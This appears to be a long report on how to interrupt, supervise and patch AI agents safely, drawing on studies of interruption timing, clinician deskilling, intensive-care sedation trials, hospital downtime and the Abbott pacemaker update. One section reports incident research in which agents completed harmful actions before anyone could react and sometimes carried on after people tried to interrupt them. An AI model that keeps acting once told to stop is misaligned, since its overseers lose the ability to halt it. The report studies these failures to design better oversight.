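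McFarlane tested four ways of timing an interruption on 36 people, most of them students. They played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Each diplomat had to bounce three times, in three different places, to survive. Small puzzles about matching shapes or colours covered the game while it kept running. Each round lasted four and a half minutes and contained 59 diplomats and 80 puzzles.

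| Method | When the puzzle appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as it was due | Promptest answers, but the most mistakes on the puzzles |
| Negotiated | A brief flash announced it, and the player chose when to start | Most diplomats saved, but puzzles waited longer and more went undone than with immediate interruption |
| Mediated | Usually when few diplomats were on the screen | No significant improvement over immediate interruption in diplomats saved |
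| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Fewest switches between tasks, and fewest diplomats saved |

McFarlane concludes that negotiation is best overall, but that immediate interruption is best when even small delays in handling the interruption matter a lot. This suggests that the person who has to take over should normally choose when to do it.

McFarlane's result for mediation is weaker evidence against letting software choose when to interrupt, because the program judged how busy people were only by counting the diplomats on the screen. Current software could presumably do better. The experiment also used puzzles that had nothing to do with the game. A real handover is harder because the person has to understand what the agent was doing.

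Different methods also suited different players. Seventeen ranked negotiation first and five ranked it last. Players' ratings of how well they handle interruptions didn't predict their scores, but they tended to do best with the method they liked most. It therefore seems sensible to let staff choose how an agent interrupts them, but not to rely on their word that they cope well with interruptions.

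The person taking over knows how busy they are but may not know when the agent can safely be interrupted. For a routine patch, the software could offer a clerk several safe times over the next hour and use the last one if the clerk doesn't choose. If the agent is paying the wrong supplier, the operator shouldn't wait for the clerk. A fallback can hold all payments immediately, and the clerk can then choose when to take over the rest of the work.

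### Doctors working without their usual AI

The person taking over also has to be able to do the job, and may have become worse at it while the automation did it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the software was automatically switched on for some days and off for others.

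The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the system. Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

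It is tempting to conclude that AI made the doctors less skilled, but there are several problems with this.

The doctors' work changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they were busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

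Doctors using the AI in the second period also found adenomas in fewer patients (25.3%) than they had without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think the AI may have made up for only part of the ability the doctors had lost. But the figures would look much the same if something unrelated to AI had lowered detection for everyone. The closest comparison to switching the AI off is between days with and without it in the same period, and that difference, 25.3% against 22.4%, is small enough to be due to chance.

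Some of the drop may be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the most worrying growths, per examination on average as before, so there is no sign that they missed more of them, although the study may have been too small to detect this.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time. They use this to rule out other changes over time, but it also counts against the idea that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas. A change in attention seems more plausible. Doctors who are used to a marker on the screen may search less actively without one, and an earlier experiment found that doctors moved their eyes less when they used such software.

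In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the other parts. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. In a reply published alongside the letter, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. A study by Okumura and colleagues offers evidence against deskilling, and an editorial called *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes it as reassuring.

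The Polish study is therefore weak evidence that AI erodes skill, but it is a good reason to check whether it does. A company that relies on its staff to take over from an agent should test them without the agent every few months, instead of assuming they still work as well on their own as they did before they used it.

### People supervising AI agents

A supervisor can prevent an irreversible mistake only by noticing it and then acting in time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice mistakes. They gave each of 36 people a coding agent and six small programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a mistake that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a mistake that passed the checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

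Participants fixed 28 of the 71 mistakes that passed the checks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the work is safe to release. The six beginner programmers fixed 17% of the mistakes and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

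A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code. Even so, checking an agent's work seems to take minutes, whereas drivers in the takeover studies usually have seconds. A supervisor who has 30 seconds to approve a payment probably can't check the invoice first.

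Imperfect supervision can still be worthwhile. In the earlier invoice example of the off-switch game, paying at once was worth 2 on average, and asking someone who always judged correctly was worth 8. If the supervisor approves every good payment but catches only 39% of the bad ones, asking is worth 8 − 0.61 × 6, or about 4.3, which is still better than paying at once. This assumes that people are as good at checking invoices as they were at checking code, and that the wait does no harm.

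The experiment doesn't show whether people would step in before an irreversible action. Participants checked the agent's edits after it had made them, and could change the code for as long as they liked.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for instance with false claims that a product was about to sell out. Human supervision made these tricks less successful in 14 of 16 tasks, but people tended to look only at what the agent had selected. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live page, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

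Real incidents suggest that timing is often the bigger problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found that in 54 of 60 cases, people had either a late chance to intervene or none. Some agents completed the harmful action faster than anyone could have reacted. In 17 of 42 cases, the agent carried on after someone had tried to interrupt it. The study looked only at cases where something had gone wrong, so these figures don't show how often agents fail in general.

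*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends that interfaces group an agent's actions by goal and present updates as points where the user can intervene, instead of listing every step in order. An invoice agent could go further and pause before paying any supplier whose bank details have changed, showing the clerk the old and new details side by side. The clerk would then know what to check and have enough time to check it.

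## Hospital studies of stopping and changing treatment in intensive care

Intensive care staff routinely stop or replace things their patients depend on, and researchers have measured the effects. Doctors have run trials of stopping sedatives once a day, nurses replace the syringes that supply blood pressure drugs, and hospitals take their record systems offline for upgrades. In these cases, the drug or record system corresponds to an AI agent, and the patient corresponds to whoever depends on the agent.

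### Three trials of stopping sedation every day

Patients who can't breathe well enough on their own are put on a ventilator, a machine that pushes air through a tube in the windpipe. Most also get sedatives and painkillers continuously from a pump. The drugs can build up in the body, so a patient may still be unconscious after their lungs have recovered. Stopping the drugs for a while shows how much of them the patient still needs, but a patient who wakes up frightened might pull out the tube.

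*Daily Interruption of Sedative Infusions in Critically Ill Patients Undergoing Mechanical Ventilation* (Kress, Pohlman and colleagues, 2000) describes a trial with 128 patients in a Chicago intensive care unit. For about half of them, an investigator who wasn't treating the patient stopped the sedative and the morphine each day, starting 48 hours after the patient joined the study. The drugs stayed off until the patient was awake or too uncomfortable to continue. A patient counted as awake after doing three of four things: opening their eyes at the sound of a voice, following a person with their eyes, squeezing a hand and sticking out their tongue. For the other patients, the regular team decided whether and when to stop the drugs.

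The patients with daily interruptions were awake at some point on 85.5% of their days on sedatives, compared with 9% for the others. They also left the ventilator and the unit days earlier. Two of them pulled out their breathing tubes, neither during an interruption, compared with four in the other group. These numbers are too small to rule out an increase in risk. Kress and colleagues watched only for visible discomfort, so they couldn't tell whether patients were distressed in less obvious ways.

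*Efficacy and safety of a paired sedation and ventilator weaning protocol* (Girard, Kress and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial of 336 patients at four hospitals. Staff checked daily whether each patient could breathe without help, and for half the patients they stopped the sedatives first. Those patients breathed unaided for an average of 14.7 of the 28 study days, compared with 11.6 for the others. After a year, 44% of those patients had died, compared with 58% of the others. That is a very large benefit for a change in timing, but its true size is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from one life saved for every four patients treated to one for every 35. Girard and colleagues had no data to explain how the interruptions saved lives.

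This trial did find a harm. Sixteen patients with daily interruptions pulled out their breathing tubes, compared with six of the others. Only five of the 16 did so during an interruption or within 12 hours of one ending, roughly one for every 180 interruptions. Staff had to put the tube back within two days for five of the 16 and three of the six, which suggests many of these patients were ready to breathe on their own before staff realised.

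The largest of the three trials, Mehta, Burry and colleagues' *Daily Sedation Interruption in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Patients* (2012), covered 16 intensive care units in Canada and the United States. Nurses assessed every patient hourly and adjusted the sedating drugs to keep the patient calm but easy to wake. For half of the patients, nurses also stopped the drugs once a day, which made no difference to how soon patients came off the ventilator.

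In the table, the figure for patients with daily interruptions comes first. The days are medians.

| | Kress and colleagues | Girard and colleagues | Mehta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 128 | 335 | 423 |
| Care in the comparison group | Usual sedation | Usual sedation and a daily breathing test | Light sedation, adjusted hourly |
| Days until off the ventilator | 4.9 vs 7.3 | not given as a median | 7 vs 7 |
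| Days in intensive care | 6.4 vs 9.9 | 9.1 vs 12.9 | 10 vs 10 |
| Unplanned removal of the breathing tube | 3% vs 7% | 10% vs 4% | 5% vs 6% |

### The protocol, step by step

Girard and colleagues set out the most complete procedure. It runs every morning.

1. **Screen the patient.** Staff don't stop the drugs if the patient needs them to control seizures or alcohol withdrawal, is getting rising doses because of agitation, or is on a drug that paralyses the muscles. Signs of a poor blood supply to the heart in the past day, or of raised pressure in the skull, also rule out a stop.
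2. **Stop the sedatives.** Staff also stop painkillers that serve as sedatives, but continue any that the patient needs for pain.
3. **Watch for up to four hours.** The patient passes by opening their eyes at the sound of a voice, or by getting through the four hours without trouble. Signs of failure include lasting anxiety or pain, more than 35 breaths a minute for five minutes, blood oxygen below 88% for five minutes, and a sudden disturbance of the heart's rhythm.
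4. **If the patient fails, restart at half the previous dose.** Staff then adjust the dose until the patient is comfortable.
5. **If the patient passes, test their breathing.** After a separate safety screen, staff withdraw the ventilator's support for two hours. A patient who struggles goes straight back to the old settings. If the patient copes, staff tell the doctors, who decide whether to take out the tube.

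The screen blocked 201 of 1,140 proposed interruptions, mostly because the patient was agitated. Staff went ahead with 895, and patients passed 94% of them. In the other 58, patients failed despite having passed the screen shortly before, so the protocol needs somebody to keep watching after the interruption.

The order of the steps matters too. Patients in both groups first passed a breathing test after just under four days. But among patients who ever passed, 54% of those with daily interruptions came off the ventilator on the day they first passed, compared with 40% of the others. The patients with daily interruptions were more alert by then, so the doctors could act on the result.

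If a patient fails the breathing test, staff restore the ventilator's full support, which the patient has shown they still need. If a patient wakes up agitated, staff restart the sedative at only half the previous dose, since the patient needs some sedation but may need less than before.

The trials differed in who made the decisions. In Chicago, a research nurse watched the patient and a study doctor decided whether to restart the drugs. In the trial by Mehta and colleagues, the bedside nurse stopped the drugs and could restart them without waiting for a doctor if the patient became agitated or passed a set limit, such as a heart rate above 140, but the nurse and a doctor had to agree before ending the infusion for good. Staff could also delay an interruption for a medical procedure, and in Girard and colleagues' protocol, a failed screen ruled out an interruption for that day.

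All three trials excluded some patients before the screen. They left out people admitted after a cardiac arrest, and Mehta and colleagues also excluded patients who needed continuing deep sedation. The good safety record therefore applies to patients for whom doctors already considered a stop reasonable.

### Why the third trial found no gain

The most likely explanation is that the comparison group was already getting good care. Patients averaged 3.28 on a seven-point alertness scale with daily interruptions and 3.23 without. Hourly adjustment had presumably removed most of the excess sedation, leaving little for a daily stop to correct. In Chicago, by contrast, the comparison patients had hardly ever been awake.

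The interruptions may have been slightly counterproductive. Patients who had them received more sedative (102 mg a day compared with 82 mg) and about two-thirds more opioid painkiller, possibly because nurses gave extra doses to people who woke up uncomfortable. Nurses also rated their workload higher, at 4.2 out of 10 compared with 3.8. Mehta and colleagues are unsure whether these differences matter clinically.

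Missed interruptions probably don't explain the result, though busy nurses may have followed the plan less closely than research staff would have. The average patient had an interruption on 72% of the days when one was due, and over half of the patients missed at least one. But patients who had more than 75% of their interruptions did no better than the comparison group.

Surgical and trauma patients were an exception. They came off the ventilator after 6 days with interruptions and 13 without. The researchers had planned to analyze this group separately but had expected medical patients to benefit more. The trial included only 66 such surgical and trauma patients, so the result should be tested in a separate study before anyone relies on it.

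Current guidelines recommend neither method over the other. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Guidelines for the Prevention and Management of Pain, Agitation/Sedation, Delirium, Immobility* (Devlin, Skrobik and Gélinas, 2018) suggests light sedation and states that either daily interruption or a nurse-run protocol can achieve it. *A Focused Update to the Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Lewis, Balas and Stollings, 2025) makes five new statements about intensive care, none of them about daily interruption.

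Newer evidence also suggests that the methods have similar benefits. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative effectiveness and clinical credibility of nurse-implementable sedation strategies*, combined 39 trials with almost 12,000 patients. Compared with usual care, daily interruption gave patients 2.66 more days alive and off the ventilator in the first 28 days, and nurse-run protocols gave them 2.62 more. When the researchers grouped similar treatments, the gains were 1.84 days for daily interruption and 2.83 for nurse-run protocols, with overlapping margins of error.

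So a regular stop helps mainly when nobody is otherwise checking whether the treatment is still right. Something similar may be true of AI agents. Pausing an invoice agent daily to review its work could catch many mistakes if nobody checks it otherwise, but may only create work if a clerk already checks the payments every hour.

### Changing the syringe that holds up blood pressure

A patient can go without sedatives for hours, but some drugs must be given almost without a break. Norepinephrine raises dangerously low blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Its effect fades quickly, so a pump has to deliver it at a constant rate. The pump's syringe is small, so nurses must replace it often.

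Even a brief change in the flow can make blood pressure unstable. Cour, Bénet and colleagues (2016), in *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps*, write that this happens frequently. There are three common ways to make the change:

- **Single syringe.** The nurse stops the pump, replaces the syringe and starts the pump again. The flow stops in the meantime, and may not resume properly until the pump's gears have engaged.
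- **Double pumping.** The nurse starts a second pump while the first is still running, then gradually turns the first one down.
- **Quick change.** The nurse prepares a second pump at the same rate, then turns a valve that closes the old line and opens the new one.

Double pumping is meant to prevent a gap in the drug's delivery, but it can cause one. For a while the patient gets the drug from two pumps, and the nurse has to turn the old one down at the right speed as the blood pressure rises. *Influence of the Catecholamine Syringe Changeover Method on Patients' Blood Pressure Variability* warns that with an inexperienced operator, the pump may stop for 15 to 30 seconds during the adjustment.

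Iwamoto, Kanou and colleagues compared the two methods that use a second pump in *Modified Quick Change Method for Norepinephrine Syringe Exchange in Critically Ill Patients* (2024). They improved the quick change by squirting 4 mL out of the new syringe first, because a new plunger tends to stick. In the ten minutes after the change, average blood pressure fell by up to 8.9 mmHg with the quick change and 10.6 mmHg with double pumping. They concluded that the quick change was no worse than double pumping.

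That conclusion rests on 21 patients at one Japanese hospital, which assigned the method by month of admission instead of at random. The researchers had also decided in advance to accept a difference of up to 10 mmHg, which is generous because the quick change could have nearly doubled the fall in pressure and still have been judged acceptable.

The falls may also look worse than they were. The researchers compared the lowest of about ten readings after the change with a single reading before it. Blood pressure varies from minute to minute, so the lowest of ten readings will usually be below a single earlier one even if the change had no effect. If independent readings varied around a steady average with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, the lowest of ten would be about 7.7 mmHg below that average.

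Larger studies have had similar results. Iwamoto and colleagues cite a randomised trial that found no significant difference between the two methods, and a bigger one in which the quick change kept blood pressure steadier. The quick change doesn't remove the risk, however, as Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues (2015) note in *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults*. The evidence favours having the new pump ready before stopping the old one, but not letting both deliver the drug at once.

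At the Japanese hospital, the doctor decided whether a patient should have norepinephrine, and a nurse changed the syringe when necessary. During the trial, the nurse had to call the doctor if the upper blood pressure reading fell by 30 mmHg or more for over two minutes, or if the heart rate rose or fell by 30 beats a minute for that long. Staff can choose a good moment to change the syringe, but nobody can put off the change for long because the old syringe will soon be empty.

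### Planned downtime of hospital record systems

Hospitals also have to interrupt the computer systems that hold patients' records and carry doctors' orders. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes an upgrade at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. The hospital scheduled it for 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning and told departments in advance. Even then, 32 patients were in the emergency room and surgeons were performing four emergency operations. A large hospital may never have an hour when nobody needs the system, so its managers have to choose a time when fewer people need it and provide a fallback.

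This hospital had two fallback programs, one for looking up existing records and one for issuing urgent orders. Hundreds of people opened the programs, but doctors issued only 22 orders in the 90 minutes: ten for drugs, nine for laboratory tests and three for other examinations. Half the orders came from ordinary wards and seven from the emergency room.

On average, orders were carried out almost 19 minutes after they were issued, so one issued at 3:20 would typically still have been open when the main system was due back at 3:30. Someone has to make sure that such an order isn't lost in the switch, and that a nurse who sees it in both systems doesn't give the drug twice. An invoice agent that restarts with a payment outstanding could likewise miss the payment or make it twice.

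Restoring the records can also introduce mistakes. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* describes an unplanned failure during which two emergency departments switched to paper and a third to a spreadsheet. Staff later copied these records into the electronic system, which may have introduced errors. Their workload rose substantially during the breakdown, but the effect on crowding varied.

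Evidence about harm to patients is limited. In *No paper, but the same routines*, a study of two Norwegian hospitals, doctors told interviewers that downtime in the electronic record system was hectic but had not caused problems for their patients. Most of it was planned, so departments could prepare. One senior doctor said that when records were on paper, staff could not find them perhaps 10–20% of the time at night.

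Other findings are less reassuring. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review, cites a comparison in which patients exposed to downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital after surgery. The downtime may not have caused all of this increase, since the patients could have differed in other ways. Almost half of the hospital staff surveyed in *Electronic Health Record-Related Safety Concerns* rated a long loss of the record system as a severe risk. The paper adds that serious incidents involving these systems seem to be underreported, so a low number of reports would be weak evidence that downtime is safe.

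The hospital sets the time of a planned upgrade, and a single ward can't easily postpone it because everyone shares the system. A hospital-wide schedule is a weaker safeguard than a nurse deciding the timing for one patient. A sensible arrangement would let the doctors in charge of the emergency room, operating rooms and intensive care delay the upgrade if a patient's condition made the fallback unsafe. Nobody can postpone an unplanned failure, such as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

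### What carries over to AI agents

The sedation protocol translates fairly well to an invoice agent. Before a patch, an operator could check that no payment has an unknown outcome, that no bill is due before the patch should be finished, and that a clerk is available. If any check failed, the operator would postpone a routine patch. After the patch, the agent could restart with a lower spending limit or with a clerk approving each payment, and regain its old permissions if the first batch went well. The operator would also decide beforehand what counts as failure, such as a single duplicate payment or a bill still unpaid an hour before its deadline.

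Authority could work as it does in intensive care. The clerk on duty could restore the old version alone, but withdrawing it permanently would need a second person's agreement. This rule would suit a patch that removes something people rely on. It would be a bad rule if the old version were the dangerous one, because anyone on duty could restore it.

The studies of syringe changes support the earlier advice to have a new agent running before it replaces the old one. They also suggest that only one of the two should be able to spend money at a time. Two active invoice agents could pay the same bill twice, much as two pumps can give a patient too much of a drug. The operator could transfer permission to pay in a single step, like turning the valve.

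Other features of intensive care are harder to reproduce. A patient in trouble usually shows it within minutes, through their breathing, heart rate or movements. When an agent stops paying bills, the first sign may be a late fee two weeks later, long after a four-hour watch has ended. An operator can create earlier signs, such as a count of overdue bills, but has to know in advance which ones to look for. The operator should get this information from the bank or the accounts instead of the agent.

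Stopping a sedative also leaves no half-finished work. Nurses can stop it at any time of day if the patient is fit enough, and restart it if the patient becomes distressed. Neither is true of a database migration, so the trials show how to judge who is ready for an interruption but are little help in finding a safe point within a task.

Hospitals have also had far more practice. Girard and colleagues recorded 895 interruptions in one trial, all under the same protocol. Patients pulled out their tubes around about one in 180 of those interruptions. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 180 of its own interruptions did serious harm, a company would need about 540 interruptions with no serious harm. At one patch a week, that would take more than ten years, and the agent would be completely different software by then.

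A company with 100 similar agents could reach 540 in under six weeks, but the results wouldn't be independent, because a fault the agents shared could make every interruption go wrong. The company could also practise on copies of its own systems, which a hospital can't do with a patient, but such tests would miss anything that depends on how real suppliers and banks respond.

Bedside staffing may be the hardest part of hospital practice to copy for AI agents. Nurses in the third trial assessed patients every hour and could restart a drug at once, whereas many agents run overnight or in large numbers with nobody watching closely. A hospital can upgrade its records system at two in the morning because nurses and doctors are awake to use the fallback. An office that patches its invoice agent at that hour may disrupt fewer payments, but if the patch goes wrong, staff may not notice until morning.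 A quiet hour during the working day is probably safer for such an office.

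## Case reports of failed updates to medical devices and hospital computers

Anyone who updates the software in a patient's heart implant needs to know whether the update worked before the patient leaves the clinic, because no nurse will be watching at home. By contrast, when a syringe change goes badly, the bedside monitor shows it within minutes.

### The pacemaker update of 2017

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly or stops beating. In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters claimed hackers could attack St. Jude Medical's heart implants through the transmitters that patients keep at home. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, confirmed the weakness in January 2017, the same month Abbott completed its purchase of St. Jude.

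*Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes how an attacker close to the patient could send the pacemaker unauthorised commands or drain its battery by repeatedly waking its radio. The attack would take a lot of skill, and there were no known reports of harm.

Abbott released a patch for the pacemakers in August 2017. About 465,000 people in the United States had one of the affected models. To install the patch, a doctor or technician held a wand over the implant for about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker kept the heart beating at a fixed 67 beats a minute, and afterwards it returned to the patient's own settings. The fixed rhythm was a fallback much like the simple controller in the Simplex architecture, cruder than the normal program but adequate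 for a three-minute update.

Abbott also published how often St. Jude's earlier updates had gone wrong. The rates below come from CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, and the last column applies them to all 465,000 patients.

| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| The device reloads its old software | 0.161% | 749 |
| The device loses the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
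| The device stops working altogether | 0.003% | 14 |

In about six in seven of these malfunctions, the rollback would work as intended, leaving the patient with a working pacemaker and the same security flaw as before. The FDA's advice dealt with the other two kinds of malfunction. The agency advised staff to print or save the settings before the update so that they could enter them again, and to check afterwards that the device had left backup mode. If a patient's heart depended on the pacemaker, it advised doctors to consider doing the update somewhere with temporary pacing equipment and a replacement device at hand.

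The doctor and patient chose when to install the update, normally at the next routine visit. The FDA could not order anyone to have it, and some doctors advised against it. Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* quotes heart specialists at two hospitals who thought the benefit was too small to justify the risk. A third specialist, in Louisville, said he would discuss the update only if a patient asked, so patients who didn't know about it could not take part in the decision.

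### What happened to the patients

By late 2019 doctors had updated about 406,000 of Abbott's pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide, roughly a quarter of those in use. The company's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports a complication rate of 0.032%, or about 130 cases. Around 80 of these were discomfort from the fixed rhythm, about 28 were minor harms such as dizziness, and about 16 required further surgery. The rate of major harm, such as fainting, works out to one patient.

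In *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update*, Qian, Channels and colleagues cite a study by Saxon and colleagues, which found that doctors had to replace 9 of 220,500 pacemakers and 8 of 196,800 defibrillators because the update left them stuck in backup mode. That is about one device in 24,500, close to the published 0.003% for complete failure.

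These results are very good, but they may slightly understate the update's risk. Saxon and colleagues found that doctors were less likely to update the pacemakers of patients who depended on them. The patients most likely to faint if pacing stopped were therefore under-represented, and updating everybody would probably have caused more harm than the 0.032% figure indicates. Some problems also show up only when somebody checks the device. *Forensic, legal, and clinical aspects of deaths associated with implanted cardiac devices* (Federspiel, Potente and colleagues, 2023) cites cases in which clinics had trouble reading a pacemaker after an update, and recommends particular care with patients who depend on one.

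The defibrillators, whose patch came out in April 2018, were harder to update safely. A defibrillator can pace a slow heart and shock one that races dangerously, but the backup mode used during the update kept the pacing and turned off the shocks. So Abbott's programmer, the clinic machine that installs the update, will not start the update if the patient's heart is beating too fast, and offers it again once the rate is normal.

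This is an automatic test for a safe point, seconds before the interruption. The heart could still start racing a minute later, but the gap is short. If a patient needed one shock a year at a random time, the chance of needing it in a given three-minute window would be about one in 175,000.

A few defibrillators had a hardware fault in the part that communicates with the programmer, and they could get stuck in backup mode during the update. According to Abbott, this happened in 0.0037% of cases, and some patients had to have the device removed. Abbott then wrote new software for the programmer to prevent this, and expected it to halve the overall rate of further surgery. Three-quarters of devices had not been updated by then, so the slow uptake worked as an unplanned staged rollout. If Abbott had updated every implant overnight, the new software would have come too late to protect any of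 them.

### A patched transmitter and an unpatched implant

Abbott had patched the home transmitters first, in January 2017, with a remote update that reached nearly all the transmitters in use. Patients had to visit a clinic to have their implants updated, so for years many used a patched transmitter with an unpatched implant.

Qian and colleagues describe a 56-year-old woman who had frequent check-ups, but whose implanted defibrillator nobody had updated. One day her transmitter connected and disconnected several times in a short period. The implant's old software treated this pattern as a possible attack and switched the device to a backup mode. She was sitting on her couch when it gave her a painful shock. Two hours later it shocked her again, and she called an ambulance.

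Shocks were on in the backup mode, unlike in the mode used during updates, but they no longer followed her own settings. The device treated any heart rate above 146 beats a minute as dangerous, whereas her settings started at 160. She also had a common rhythm disorder that sometimes made her heart race but didn't call for a shock. A month earlier, it had kept her heart rate above 150 for 14 hours. Qian and colleagues think another such episode most likely set off the shocks, but they couldn't confirm it because the device stores no heart recordings in backup mode.

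This mode switch happened at a time nobody had chosen, with no one present to notice it. The fallback had been safe for three minutes in a clinic, but it was a poor one for an unknown length of time at home. Testing a fallback should include checking how long it has to last and whether anyone knows it is running.

Mismatched versions caused this failure, as they did in the earlier supplier directory example. The transmitter and the implant were separate products updated on different schedules, and a change to one made the other mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack. An invoice agent could fail in the same way. If a company patched the program that connects its agent to the bank, and the new version retried dropped connections more often, the agent's old fraud monitor might mistake the retries for a break-in and freeze every payment.

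Abbott's newer implant software responds better to a suspected attack. It turns off the implant's radio until somebody checks the device in person, and leaves the heart settings alone. The older response changed all the heart settings the patient depended on just to close the radio channel. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be cutting its connection to a suspicious outside service while it continues work that doesn't need that service.

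### Updating or leaving the flaw in place

The update gave a pacemaker patient about a one in 24,500 chance of needing a replacement device. On safety alone, it was worthwhile if an equally serious attack over the device's remaining life was more likely than that. One heart specialist in the article that Fox Business carried put the chance of a hack at one in a billion, which would make the update about 40,000 times as dangerous as the flaw. However, the specialist did not mean that figure literally, and nobody had a reliable estimate.

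The record since then favours the sceptics. In *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, Menon (2026) examined all 18 cybersecurity alerts that the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025. Menon rated nearly all of the flaws as high severity, yet the FDA had no reports of injuries or deaths from them. But undetected attacks go unreported, and Woods, Coravos and Corman (2019) point out in *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* that most devices lack activity logs, so manufacturers may not know about some of the harm. Past attacks are also a weak guide to future ones, because attackers can change their plans.

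Saxon and colleagues concluded that putting off the update was justifiable. That seems right for patients who depended on their pacemakers, especially if the device was due for replacement soon. New devices came with the patch already installed, and it is safest to patch a pacemaker before implantation because nobody depends on it yet.

Accidental resets strengthen the case for updating the defibrillators. Abbott followed roughly 83,000 devices of the three affected families through home transmitters, and 0.30% of them, or about 250, had switched themselves to backup mode. As a share of worldwide sales, the figure was 0.19%. All of these devices had the old software. Abbott's rate for complications of any kind from updating a defibrillator was 0.011%, so a reset without the update was around 17 to 27 times as likely as a complication with it. Many resets may have hurt nobody, and a clinic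 can restore the settings, as it did for this patient. Even so, the flaw turned out to be more dangerous than it looked in 2018, because it could cause a reset without any hacker being involved. Qian and colleagues, one of whom worked for Abbott, called in their clinic's remaining patients. Sixty-one came, and none had an adverse reaction to the update.

A doctor in November 2019 could also have waited a few months for the programmer software that would stop defibrillators getting stuck. Waiting would avoid a 0.0037% risk of a stuck device. But if the resets were spread evenly over the three and a half years after the transmitter patch, three more months with the old software carried about a 0.02% risk of a reset, nearly six times as high. A reset usually needs only a clinic visit, though, while a stuck device may need an operation. Either choice was reasonable, and the difference was tiny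 for any one patient. Operators of AI agents will often face the same choice with higher risks, because a flaw in an agent that anyone can email is much easier to exploit than one in a pacemaker.

### A virus scan during a heart procedure

A doctor chose when to run the pacemaker update, but some maintenance jobs on hospital computers start on a timer, whatever the computer is being used for.

On 8 February 2016, doctors were performing a cardiac catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart. They were monitoring the patient with Merge Hemo, a system that sends the patient's readings to a PC. In the middle of the procedure, the PC lost contact with the rest of the system and the monitor went black, so the staff could no longer see the patient's physiological data (HIPAA Journal, 2016). The patient lay sedated for about five minutes while the staff restarted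 the program, and the doctors then finished the procedure successfully.

International Business Times' *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation* explains that the hospital had set its security software to scan for viruses every hour, against the manufacturer's advice. A scan would have a 75% chance of starting during a 45-minute procedure, and would always start during one that lasted an hour or more. Unless the setting was new, scans must have coincided with earlier procedures too, so the scan probably caused a failure only in combination with something else. Testing the set-up once or twice might not have revealed the problem.

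Healthcare Dive reports that investigators attributed the incident to the customer's set-up of the software. The hospital had ignored good advice, but a safeguard built into the machine is stronger than one that depends on every hospital following the manual. Merge Hemo could have blocked scans whenever a patient was connected, just as Abbott's programmer blocks an update when the heart is racing. Scanning at three in the morning would be better than scanning every hour, but checking for a patient is more reliable because hospitals also do emergency procedures at night, as the earlier example of planned downtime showed.

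AI agents run on ordinary computers with similar background jobs. A backup can lock a database, a password can expire, or an automatic restart can cut off a payment, without anyone deciding to interrupt the agent. Operators who plan for stops and patches should also list these jobs, and either delay them until the agent reaches a safe point or make sure the agent can handle them at any time.

### Updates that wait for a restart

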